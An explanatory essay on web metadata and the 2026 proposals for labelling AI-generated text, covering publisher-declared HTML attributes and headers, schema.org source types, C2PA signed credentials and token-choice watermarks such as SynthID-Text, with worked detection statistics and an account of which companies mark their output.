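Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in June 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined later that year. It is a shared vocabulary for describing the things a page is about, such as products, recipes, events and job openings. Authors mostly write it in JSON-LD, a block of data that sits apart from the visible text:

```html
<script type="application/ld+json">
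{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "headline": "Mill Bridge closes on Monday"
}
</script>
```

In return, a search engine may show a rich result, which is a listing with extras such as a price, a photograph or a star rating. These extras make the listing more eye-catching and attract more clicks, but they have no direct effect on its rank.

Structured data (schema.org and similar vocabularies) has been adopted far more widely than most web metadata. The Web Data Commons project at the University of Mannheim, which extracts this data from a large public crawl, found it on 5.7% of pages in 2010 and 30% in November 2015, according to *WebDataCommons releases 24.4 billion quads RDFa, Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD and Microformat data*. In the October 2024 crawl, Brinkmann (2025) reported it on 51.25% of 2.4 billion pages and 44% of 37.4 million sites. The Web Almanac,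 which uses a different crawl, found it on 50% of home pages in 2025. JSON-LD alone was on 52.9% of websites in February 2026, according to W3Techs' *Structured data* (2026).

Much of the growth was in markup for things that search engines display. Between 2017 and 2024 the number of sites with product markup rose from 581,000 to 3.3 million, and the number with job posting markup rose from 7,000 to 63,000. Vocabulary without an obvious use has spread less. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) describes the monthly usage counts that Google and the schema.org community began to publish in June 2026. PPC Land's article on the counts, *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data*, picked out 3,779 terms that fewer than 1,000 domains use.

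Millions of shops now describe their goods in one vocabulary, which is close to the shared scheme for washing machines that Doctorow thought competing manufacturers would never agree on. They didn't have to agree, because a few search engines wrote the vocabulary and offered a reward for using it. Publishing software also got around authors' laziness, which Doctorow thought no amount of ease of use would cure, by adding the markup for them. An earlier edition of the Web Almanac's *Structured Data* chapter warned that content management systems, themes and plugins often generate the markup, so its presence need not reflect a decision by the site's owner.

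To limit cheating, Google's guidelines forbid marking up content that visitors cannot see, and a program can compare the price in the JSON-LD block with the price on the page. If a human reviewer at Google finds a violation, the page loses its rich results but keeps its ordinary ranking. The penalty is mild because it leaves the page in the same position as a competitor's page that never used the markup.

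Comparing markup with the visible page shows only whether the two agree, and a page can pass that test and still be dishonest. Many businesses published glowing reviews of themselves on their own sites and marked them up, and the markup matched because the reviews were visible. In September 2019 Google stopped showing star ratings for such reviews, evidently because it couldn't tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones. The adoption figures above don't measure how often the markup is true.

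Software that adds markup by default can keep adding it after it stops being useful. Meusel reported that over 99% of sites with JSON-LD in the November 2015 crawl used it to describe their search box, so that Google could show one in their listings. Google withdrew that feature in November 2024, but a year later `SearchAction`, the markup for it, was still among the most common types on the web.

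### Conditions for reliable metadata

Four conditions seem to separate the metadata that lasted from the metadata that failed. A machine acts on it, somebody can check it, lying costs something, and software adds it without being asked. The cases meet them unevenly:

| Metadata | A machine acted on it | Check | Cost of lying | Added by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords tag | Search engines, in the 1990s | None that worked | None | Not on the evidence here |
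| P3P compact policy | Internet Explorer | None | Legal liability, which the FTC had not enforced by 2010 | By some hosts; others copied it |
| `nofollow` in comments | Google | None | None | Yes |
| `nofollow` or `sponsored` on paid links | Google | Patterns of linking | Search penalty | Seldom |
| Schema.org markup | Google, Bing | Visible page | Loss of rich results | Yes |

When machines act on metadata, authors have a reason to supply it and a reason to falsify it. Without the other safeguards, this can leave things worse than before. Few sites would have sent false privacy policies if Internet Explorer had ignored P3P.

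The `nofollow` label in comments is the clearest case of metadata that worked without checks or penalties. Google didn't check for it or penalize sites that left it off, but site owners used it anyway because the disadvantage fell on somebody else. Likewise, nobody gains by declaring the wrong language for a page. Checks and penalties therefore matter mainly where the person who writes the metadata would gain by lying. AI labels may or may not create that incentive, depending on who applies them. A chatbot company that marks its output loses little if the mark embarrasses a customer, whereas a publisher that marks its own articles may lose readers.

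Automatic tools are also less dependable than the schema.org figures suggest, because they spread mistakes as efficiently as good markup. The hosting service Tripod alone produced 23% of the faulty P3P privacy policies. Tools can also produce metadata that hardly anything reads. About 2% of sites have an `llms.txt` file, which is meant to give language models a simplified version of the site. Google doesn't use these files, and a single search-optimisation plugin generated 39.6% of them.

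For AI labels, the hardest condition to meet is that someone can check them. A search engine can compare the price in a page's markup with the price shown to readers, and it can spot paid links because sellers tend to link in unnatural patterns. Nothing on a page shows as reliably whether a model drafted it.

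## Labels that publishers write into pages

A publisher normally knows whether a model helped write an article, so the simplest AI label is a declaration by the publisher. Since 2023, several people have proposed such labels for the web. Most go into a page's HTML, and one goes into the HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of the page. The proposals differ in how much of a page one label covers and in what its values mean.

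### One page under four schemes

Suppose the local news site adds a summary box to its bridge article. A reporter wrote the article, and a language model wrote the summary.

```html
<article>
  <h1>Mill Bridge closes on Monday</h1>
  <div id="brief">
    <h2>In brief</h2>
    <p>Repairs will close the bridge. Buses will use Ferry Road.</p>
  </div>
  <p>Engineers will replace two cables.</p>
</article>
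```

The proposal by evayde, issue 9479 in the WHATWG's public tracker, adds a tag to the page's `head`, the part that browsers do not display. Its value can be `all`, `partially` or `none`, and the bridge page would get this:

```html
<meta name="ai-generated" content="partially">
```

An automated reader cannot tell from this whether the model wrote the box or the article. If a search engine ranked such pages lower, a two-sentence summary would hurt the reporter's work. evayde called labelling parts of a page "an unsolved problem" and reluctantly suggested an attribute, as in `<span ai-generated="true">`. In September 2023 Monahan, in *I wish to propose a META tag for AI Generated content*, tried putting a similar `meta` tag inside the relevant `div`. The tag was in the wrong `div` in Monahan's example, and a reply on the same mailing list pointed out that W3C's specifications do not allow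 a `meta` element inside a `div`.

Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, takes the label out of the HTML altogether. Abaris wrote the proposal as an Internet-Draft, the format in which people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises HTTP. The news site's server would send a line like this with the page:

```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-modified, provider="ExampleAI"
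```

The other modes are `none`, `ai-originated` and `machine-generated`, and optional keys give the model, the reviewer and the date. Abaris lists summaries of human-written text among the examples of `ai-modified`, so that mode clearly fits the bridge page. A crawler can read the header without parsing HTML, and the header works equally well for a PDF. But it covers the whole response and disappears when somebody saves the page. Many authors on hosted platforms cannot set headers. Abaris warns that the header is trivial to fake and forbids programs from relying on it for security decisions.

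The draft's example contains a small mistake. It separates the five keys with semicolons, but in the HTTP syntax that the draft adopts, commas separate entries and semicolons attach details to the entry before them. A program that followed that syntax would find one entry, `mode`, with the other four keys attached to it as details.

In January 2026 Weekly (2026) announced an attribute that authors could put on any element, so that each part of a page can have its own label:

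```html
<article>
  <h1>Mill Bridge closes on Monday</h1>
  <aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated" ai-provider="ExampleAI">
    <h2>In brief</h2>
    <p>Repairs will close the bridge. Buses will use Ferry Road.</p>
  </aside>
  <section ai-disclosure="none">
    <p>Engineers will replace two cables.</p>
  </section>
</article>
```

The attribute has four values, which Search Engine Journal's *Why Proposal To Label Sections Of AI Generated Content Is Controvesial* explains roughly as follows:

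- `none`: AI had no part in the text.
- `ai-assisted`: a person wrote the text, and AI edited or refined it.
- `ai-generated`: AI wrote the text, and a person prompted it, reviewed it or both.
- `autonomous`: AI wrote the text without human oversight.

A matching `meta` tag for the whole page adds a fifth value, `mixed`, which would apply to the bridge page. If the site's software publishes summaries that no editor reads, the box should be labeled `autonomous` instead of `ai-generated`.

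The last scheme needs no new HTML. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of "digital source types", and schema.org has adopted them as values of a property called `digitalSourceType`. In JSON-LD, the site could label the box by pointing to it:

```html
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "headline": "Mill Bridge closes on Monday",
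  "hasPart": {
    "@type": "WebPageElement",
    "cssSelector": "#brief",
    "digitalSourceType":
      "https://schema.org/TrainedAlgorithmicMediaDigitalSource"
  }
}
</script>
```

If a developer later renames `brief`, the label will point to nothing, and visitors will see no change, as with an outdated `longdesc` address.

The IPTC's terms fit text awkwardly because they were designed around pictures. IPTC guidance includes examples for text but describes image and video files as the primary use. The term for work made partly by AI is "composite with trained algorithmic media", but according to IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting*, it is meant for things like pictures in which AI has repainted an area or extended the scene beyond the frame. A commenter on Eden's post uses the term on a personal blog for posts "written with AI", which is reasonable, though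 software based only on the IPTC's explanation might interpret it as marking a retouched photograph.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The HTML standard contains none of the proposed tags or attributes. The WHATWG's maintainers marked evayde's issue "needs implementer interest", which means it cannot advance until browser makers want it. Weekly entered the attribute in Chrome's public list of features and asked Mozilla and the team behind Safari's engine for their positions, but those requests don't commit either of them to supporting it. Crawlers could read the attribute without help from browsers, but readers would see it only if browsers displayed it, and another of Eden's commenters was already wondering how to press browser makers, especially Google, to do so.

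A publisher who adopts the `ai-disclosure` attribute breaks the rules of HTML. The standard allows custom attributes only if their names begin with `data-`, and those are meant for a site's own scripts, not for outside software. A validator would report `ai-disclosure` as an unknown attribute, one of the most common errors in Opera's 2008 survey.

Weekly and Abaris began working together in a W3C community group, which anyone can propose and join. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, the group aims to help publishers comply with the transparency article of the EU's AI Act, and W3C's hosting does not imply endorsement. The group is small, with 15 messages in its W3C mail archive between February and July 2026. It held its first public meeting in May. By autumn it had a final draft report ready for a ratification vote on 5 October (W3C, 2026). Ratification could settle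 the vocabulary but could not add the attribute to HTML, which the WHATWG now maintains.

The HTTP header has made less progress. The first version, Abaris (2025), expired after six months, and the January 2026 version expired on 3 August.

The schema.org property is official, but few sites use it. Its reference page, *digitalSourceType*, listed it on fewer than 1,000 domains in August 2026, although about half of all sites use some schema.org markup. The list of values, *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, is still in schema.org's "new" area, where terms await feedback from sites that use them. One reason for the low use may be that publishers benefit from labeling images rather than text. IPTC reports that Google shows the source type of images in its "About this image" feature.

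Publishing software has started to add labels anyway. Drupal's *What machines see* documents a module for Drupal, a widely used content management system, that writes both a JSON-LD block and a tag such as this:

```html
<meta name="ai-disclosure"
  content="ai_summarized; required=undetermined; icon=ai_generated">
```

The tag has the same name as Weekly's but a different format, so a program written for Weekly's five values would not understand it. The middle entry records whether the site must disclose its use of AI. An earlier version of the module used `0` and `1` there, but `0` could mean either that somebody had assessed the page and found no duty to disclose or that nobody had assessed it. The developers replaced the numbers with words, and had to tell anyone already reading the old format about the change. *Desk9 AI Content Disclosure*, for WordPress, uses another format, which its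 makers call experimental and non-standard.

Schema.org avoided this fragmentation because a few search engines chose one vocabulary and rewarded its use. No company with that kind of influence has chosen a format for labels on text.

### The dispute over the aside element

Weekly's published example puts a human-written investigation in a `section` and its AI summary in an `aside`, like the bridge page above. Search Engine Journal objected to both elements. An `aside` is for content only indirectly related to the main text, such as a list of other articles, but a summary, whoever wrote it, condenses the main text. A `section` is for grouping content by theme, not for declaring authorship.

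The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the HTML standard allows an `aside` to hold a pull quote (a sentence repeated from the article in large type), and a summary box is similar. The second objection does not apply to Weekly's own `section`, which starts with a heading and covers one subject, so it would be correct even without the label. It does apply to the bridge page, where the `section` has no heading and exists only to hold the attribute. A `div` would be correct there because it has no meaning of its own.

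Neither objection counts against the attribute itself. A paragraph with a `lang` attribute is still a paragraph, and authorship, like language, is independent of the text's role on the page. Eden also considered putting AI into the language tag, as in `en-GB-x-AI-deepblue`, but listed this as a bad idea.

The elements in the example still matter, because developers copy examples, as they copied Microsoft's faulty P3P policy. If developers learn from Weekly's example to put AI text in an `aside`, they will do so even when it is part of the main text, and Firefox's reader view, which strips `aside` elements from articles, will remove it.

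### Four claims in one value

A label can state which tool produced a text, how much a person contributed, who reviewed it, and who is responsible for it. Abaris has separate keys for the model and the reviewer. The `digitalSourceType` property describes only how the text was produced, though the same block of schema.org markup can name a responsible author or publisher. Weekly's attribute can name the model and its provider, but its main value describes both AI contribution and human review. The first three possible values form a scale of how much AI contributed, and `autonomous` means that nobody reviewed the text.

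The same text can therefore fit two values. If a reporter writes an article and the site's software has a model polish it after the reporter last sees it, the article is `ai-assisted` in terms of the AI's contribution and `autonomous` in terms of human oversight.

Weekly presented the attribute to a W3C group in March 2026, and the minutes, W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026), record several more problems of this kind. One participant found `none` odd because `ai-disclosure="none"` could mean that the publisher discloses nothing. Janina Sajka asked about image descriptions that software generates without human review. Weekly thought `autonomous` would fit and could go on a caption. The scribe noted that this would not work for the `alt` attribute, where most such descriptions are, because HTML attributes can't have attributes of their own. Pierre-Antoine Champin asked about content from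 databases and sensors, such as a live bus timetable. Weekly was inclined to call this `autonomous` too, since no person reviews it before publication, but another participant objected that the label would then no longer be an AI disclosure.

The four values have the most trouble with texts that a person and a model made together:

| Text | Who chose the words | Weekly's value | Abaris's mode |
|---|---|---|---|
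| An essay that a model translated from Portuguese | Model | `ai-assisted`, or perhaps `ai-generated` | `ai-modified` |
| A letter in which a model corrected three commas | Person | `ai-assisted` | `none` or `ai-modified` |
| An article that a person wrote from a model's outline | Person | None fits well | `ai-modified` or `ai-originated` |
| A model's draft that a person rewrote | Mostly the person | `ai-generated` | `ai-originated` |

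A person wrote the essay that the model translated, which suggests the label `ai-assisted`, but the model chose every English word. A watermark would mark the translation as the model's, so a publisher's honest label could appear to contradict the watermark.

Weekly's `none` excludes any AI involvement, so the letter whose commas AI corrected gets the same label as the essay. Under Abaris's definitions, the letter fits both `none`, which permits AI use short of substantive modification, and `ai-modified`, which includes grammar checking.

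For the article written from an outline, `none` is false, and `ai-assisted` describes AI refining a person's text, the reverse of what happened. Weekly suggested at the meeting that the test might be who wrote the first draft. Max Gendler, one of the group's chairs, replied that first drafts take very different forms, such as rough notes that a person gives a model to write up as a memo. If notes and outlines count as drafts, the memo is `ai-assisted` even though the model wrote every sentence, and the article is `ai-generated` even though a person wrote every sentence. Weekly agreed that this was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal.

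A rewritten AI draft gets the same label as one that somebody glanced at before publishing. One of Eden's commenters mostly uses AI by correcting its poor output and checking its sources, and complained that this case had no label of its own.

### If nearly everything is AI-assisted

Weekly told the same meeting that within a few years "100% of web content" would be at least partly AI-assisted. If that is right, an honest `ai-assisted` label will give an automated reader no new information, and nearly every page labelled `none` will be labelled dishonestly.

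The trend partly supports the forecast. Egami and Hamasaki (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, cite a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 74% of newly detected pages in April 2025 contained AI content. The study covered only new pages, and since few pages had labels, the count must depend on software that guesses from the text. The count also treats a page with one AI paragraph the same as a page written entirely by AI. The forecast is most plausible if "assisted" includes spelling correction, which is the kind of assistance readers have least reason to care about.

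Resnik and Hosseini would set a higher threshold for research papers, requiring disclosure only when the use of AI was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. This would exempt the letter with the three commas, but authors would have to decide what is significant, and they have a stake in that decision.

Another option is to describe AI involvement in more detail, and a participant in the March meeting recommended an existing attribution scheme with more categories. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale can work, because a passage may be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or traceable and poorly checked. Xexéo therefore rates each document, section or paragraph separately for form, generation and evaluation, and an extended version adds intent, control and traceability. Such ratings could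 distinguish the translated essay from the corrected letter, and text that a person carefully rewrote from text they only glanced at.

Xexéo's scheme makes more work for authors. Xexéo designed it for academic writing, where an editor can refuse a manuscript that lacks a proper statement. The engineering society IEEE already asks authors to name the AI system, the sections it affected and the level of use. A study of a disclosure form called DAISY suggests that structured questions can make authors' statements more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. But no editor checks most web pages before publication, and paragraph-by-paragraph attribution would have the same weakness as markup for form fields and tables, because somebody has to think about each item.

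Software can supply some of the detail instead. Egami and Hamasaki's system records the prompt, the model and its settings as the model generates text, and signs the record. To test whether the record was useful, they trained a small model on AI outputs. The small model met 47.3% of the requirements in a benchmark when they used the record to pick the outputs that best followed their prompts, and 45.45% when they picked outputs at random. The gain is small and goes to whoever reuses the text. Egami and Hamasaki concede that publishers who want direct, short-term gains may have little incentive to adopt the system.

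### Whether declared labels ask the same work

Step 3 of the pessimistic case is that an AI label requires the same work from the same people as semantic markup. Declared labels do depend on the same authors, developers and publishing software that were supposed to supply headings and image descriptions.

Labeling AI text takes less markup, since one attribute can cover an article, but it is harder to do correctly. Coombs and colleagues' argument that descriptive markup is easy does not extend to AI labels. People can recognize a heading by looking at it, but an editor cannot tell by looking at a freelancer's article whether it started as a model's outline. Even a freelancer who remembers exactly what happened may not know which of the four values applies. A template can add `nav` to every page, but it cannot supply the right AI label for the next article, because the label depends on how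 that article is produced.

Software removes this difficulty when it produces the text. The news site's summary tool can insert the box and its label together, with no work from the reporter. The Drupal module's design, described in Drupal's *[Meta] ai_disclosure*, also covers writing tools that an editor uses inside the system. The tool suggests a label, and the editor accepts or dismisses it. Neither method works when a writer drafts an article in a separate chatbot and pastes it in, because the system receives only the words. For those texts step 3 holds and, if anything, understates how much work the author must do to label them.

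## Signed metadata and watermarks for text

If a reader copies the ten-word summary from the bridge page into a text message, nothing in the message shows that a model wrote it. The message doesn't include the `aside` element or its `ai-disclosure` attribute, because text messages don't support HTML. It also lacks the JSON-LD block and the HTTP header, because neither was part of what the reader selected.

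Labels get lost because markup keeps descriptions separate from the words they describe. Engineers have two ways around this problem. Signed metadata attaches a record that identifies its issuer, and one version stores the record in invisible characters that a reader copies along with the text. A watermark puts the label into the choice of words.

### How a signed credential works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that includes news organisations, device makers and AI companies. Its records, called Content Credentials, rely on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes, and changing a single byte produces a different code. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching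 public key.

Suppose the news site's summary tool also saves each summary as a PDF. Under the technical specification from C2PA (2026), the tool would build a credential like this:

1. It writes several statements, called assertions, such as that an AI system created the file, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the PDF, leaving out the bytes where the credential will go, and adds the hash as another assertion.
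3. It lists the assertions in a record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It stores the assertions, the claim and the signature inside the PDF.

A program that checks the PDF later uses the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the claim, and a certificate to identify the signer. It then compares the assertions with the claim, computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If somebody has changed even a comma, the hashes differ. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it passes these checks, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's Trust List.

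A trusted result proves that a known signer made those statements about exactly that file. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, and C2PA's principles rule out judging whether they are. If the news site signed an article itself and left out the model's part in it, the credential would pass every check, just as well-formed but false privacy policies passed Leon and colleagues' program.

It therefore matters who signs. A publisher's signature adds little to a declared label on the publisher's own website, because readers can already see whose site they are on. The signature becomes useful once the file leaves the site. A signature from the AI company is better evidence, because the company knows its system produced the file and usually has less to lose by admitting it.

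C2PA also tests products. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. In February, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, so the programme has probably tested only a small part of the software in use. C2PA warns buyers that the output of untested products may not work with other companies' tools.

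### Credentials for plain text and web pages

C2PA added plain text documents only in version 2.3 of its standard, in January 2026. Version 2.4, the current one, offers three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. (Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells services for it.)

On a web page, the preferred method is a link in the `head` to a credential stored elsewhere:

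```html
<head>
  <title>Mill Bridge closes on Monday</title>
  <link rel="c2pa-manifest" href="https://example.com/bridge.c2pa">
</head>
```

A publisher can also put the whole credential into a `script` element. Either way, the credential is lost when somebody copies a paragraph, as Weekly's attribute is. It also works poorly on pages that servers generate anew for each visit. If the hash covers the whole page, a visitor's name or a new list of headlines in the HTML will break the match, just as a changed comma would.

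The second method is for source code and similar files, where the credential, or a link to it, goes inside a comment.

Only the third method is meant to survive copying. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set which of two forms the preceding character takes, such as a plain or coloured heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of a credential as one selector and add the string to the end of a text. One example in C2PA's specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for the credential. At that size, the bridge summary would be 57 ordinary characters followed by more than 4,000 invisible ones.

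In January 2026, Constable and Hadley, two members of the Unicode community, objected to the scheme in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (2026). They argue that it uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. Unicode's technical committee had already discussed a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare AI use, and had broadly agreed with reviewers who considered such information "higher-level markup". Unicode once had invisible characters for marking a text's language but deprecated them, and HTML uses the `lang` attribute for that purpose. Unicode's maintainers thus still think that descriptions of a text belong in the markup, not in its characters. Constable and Hadley also report that Microsoft planned to argue that the EU's marking duty should not cover plain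 text.

Encypher says the string can persist through copying, which is probably true when someone copies the whole text. But copying one sentence from the middle leaves the string behind, and if someone adds a sentence, the text no longer matches the hash. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, considers methods of this kind immature and easy to defeat.

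### A label made of word choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate a probability, and software picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Often several candidates would work equally well. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed replacing the random numbers used for this choice with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players move by the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is the same for the players, but somebody who knows pi and has a record of the moves can check whether they match the digits.

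Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a watermark of this family, in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a simplified version with one round and one token per word, suppose the model gives `close` and `shut` a probability of 50% each after "Repairs will".

1. The software draws two candidates at random. Say it gets `close` and `shut`.
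2. It feeds the secret key, the preceding words and each candidate into a function that returns 0 or 1 with equal frequency. Say `close` gets 1 and `shut` gets 0.
3. The candidate with the higher number wins, so the software writes `close`. If the numbers are equal, it picks one at random. If it drew the same word twice, that word wins whatever its number.

In another sentence the function might assign 1 to `shut`, so the watermark doesn't favor `close` in general. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps the probability p that the model gave it. Both draws produce the word with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the word is chosen half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

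To check a text, a program with the key computes the number for each word and takes the average. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. A human writer's words have no connection with the key, so their average should be close to 0.5. In marked text, a winner that beat a different word has a 1 unless both candidates had a 0, so its expected number is 0.75. A word drawn twice had no opponent, and its expected number is 0.5. With two equally likely candidates, the draws match half the time, and the expected average is:

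```
0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625
```

The average for unmarked text also varies by chance. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of words. For 50 words it is about 0.071, so the expected score of a marked text is only 1.8 standard errors above chance. For 200 words it is about 0.035, and the expected score is 3.5 standard errors above. If the checker falsely flags 1% of human texts, it will catch about a quarter of the marked 50-word texts and nine in ten of the marked 200-word texts.

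Researchers usually report results at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Puccetti points out that a service with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. At that level, the one-round scheme needs about 360 words to have an even chance of detecting a marked text.

More rounds give more evidence per word. With two rounds, the software draws four candidates, then uses a second set of numbers to choose between the two first-round winners. In the `close` and `shut` case, the second set has an expected average of 0.609, slightly lower than the first because the two winners are more often the same word. With both sets, a 50-word text scores 2.3 standard errors above chance, up from 1.8 with one.

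No number of rounds helps where the model has only one sensible option. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Nearly every draw is "Mathematica", so there is no contest and no signal. Much computer code is equally constrained. The one-round scheme weakens quickly as the draws match more often:

| Share of draws that match | Expected average | 50 words | 200 words | 1,000 words |
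|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 0.563 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The last three columns give the expected score, in standard errors above chance. A text in the bottom row needs 5,000 words to reach the score that a text in the top row reaches with 200.

The pasted bridge summary is close to the worst case for detecting a watermark because it has only ten words, two of which are the name of a road. Even if the model had a free choice at every word, the summary's expected score under the one-round scheme would be 0.8 standard errors above chance, so a detector could not distinguish it from human writing.

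Google tested whether users notice the watermark by turning it on for part of Gemini's traffic. Over nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy people, but ratings might not reveal a small loss of accuracy in specialised text. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

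Older "red/green" watermarks produce a stronger signal but somewhat distort the model's word choices. For each position, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into green and red words, then raises the probability of the green ones. In Puccetti's example, 72 of 100 tokens in a marked passage are green, 4.4 standard errors above chance. In an unmarked passage, 51 of 91 are green, 1.15 above chance.

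Coombs and colleagues wanted descriptive markup to keep labels beside the text, where any program could read them and an author could correct them without changing a word. Both kinds of watermark instead put the label in the words themselves, where only somebody with the key can read it and nobody can correct it without rewriting the text. In its usual form, a watermark conveys a single fact. However, it survives copying and requires nothing from the author, so step 3 of the pessimistic case does not apply to it.

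### Proofread, translated and reformatted text

A mark that authors don't control may turn up where they don't expect it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (12 August 2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could "stamp those documents with an AI signature". Anthropic's explanation, published two days later, suggests that the risk differs greatly among those tasks.

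If Claude corrects ten words in a 400-word press release, it retypes the whole release, but nearly every word has only one sensible option, the one the person wrote. Only the ten corrections involve a choice, and in the one-round scheme they would raise the expected score by about 0.1 standard errors, which is undetectable. When Claude translates the release instead, it chooses every word. If all 400 choices were as free as the one between `close` and `shut`, the score would be about 5 standard errors above chance. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark.

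Formatting doesn't change the words, so it adds hardly any watermark. But when Claude creates a file of a supported type, such as a PNG image, it attaches a C2PA credential, even if a person wrote every word in the picture. Axios is therefore right about translation and partly right about formatting. Whether it is right about cleaning up text depends on how much the model changed, from fixing commas to rewriting paragraphs.

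A Claude mark thus shows that Claude processed the text, but not that Claude is its author. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The watermark roughly records who chose the words. The essay translated from Portuguese carries a strong mark, while an article that a person wrote from a model's outline carries none. If a person completely rewrites a model's draft, the mark disappears, although Weekly's scheme would still label the text `ai-generated`.

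### Which companies mark text

The EU's marking duty has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (ComplianceHub.wiki, 2026). InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reported that the major companies had responded with text watermarks and signed metadata, but their public commitments for text differ widely.

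Anthropic has published the most detail. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes certain generation settings. Anthropic says the marks apply worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit them to the EU. Anyone can check a file for a Claude credential with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview, so ordinary readers cannot check whether Claude wrote an article. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, EU civil society groups and some business customers can apply to use the detector. Anthropic also warns that short, heavily edited or paraphrased passages may show no mark, and that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

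Google has the longest experience with watermarking text, having put SynthID-Text into Gemini before any law required it. Puccetti found in August 2025 that people had to join a waiting list to use Google's detector. Google also released the method as open code with the AI platform Hugging Face, whose *Introducing SynthID Text* explains how developers can add the watermark to their own models and detect it with a classifier. Developers can't use this code to check text from Gemini, because Google keeps Gemini's key private.

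OpenAI has marked images more thoroughly than text. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published in June, backed the EU's code of practice on marking and described C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks on its images, along with a public page for checking them. It listed no mark for text. In late August the newsletter God of Prompt reported that OpenAI had not publicly deployed a text watermark in ChatGPT. Both accounts predate the December deadline, so ChatGPT's text may carry a mark now. Whether it does would greatly affect the labelling rate, because ChatGPT is among the most widely used sources of AI text.

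About 190 organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, have signed the code. Signing commits them to mark output, but it isn't evidence that each product already does. When Puccetti finished the study in January 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Mistral offered a way to check whether a text came from its models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to mark. The software that picks the words adds a watermark like SynthID-Text, and whoever runs the model controls that software and can turn the watermark off. Puccetti discusses an alternative called structural marking, which builds the pattern into the model's own parameters. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on data that included 5% watermarked text, and the mark was detectable in the model's output. The signal is weaker than an ordinary watermark, so a detector needs longer texts, and further training can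 gradually remove it.

### Marks that survive editing and marks that resist forgery

Suppose somebody changes the date of a bridge closure in a 400-word article that has a strong watermark. The detector still finds the mark because nearly all the words are still the model's. People trying to identify AI text want this, since a watermark that vanished with the first spelling correction would be useless. But a reader who trusts the detector may blame the AI company for a false date that a person inserted.

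Signed metadata has the opposite strengths. The new date would break the hash, so nobody could pass off the altered article as the signed one. An honest editor who fixed a typo would also break it, and a reader who copied the text out of the file would probably lose the credential altogether. Puccetti's study, one of the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), concludes that no single method meets all the requirements of the AI Act, and grades them roughly like this:

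| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Provider's log of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI text | Very high | Near-perfect, while attached | Very high |
| Editing needed to weaken it | A moderate share of the words | Any change | A significant share of the words |
| Imitating the mark | Possible in part, with considerable expertise | Not possible without undisclosed information | Possible in part, with considerable expertise |

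These grades are one expert's judgement, based on the published research, and Puccetti describes them as recommendations. In the third method, the company stores everything its system writes and searches the store for close matches. This method withstands editing best, but it requires keeping every user's conversations, which conflicts with the right to erasure in EU privacy law.

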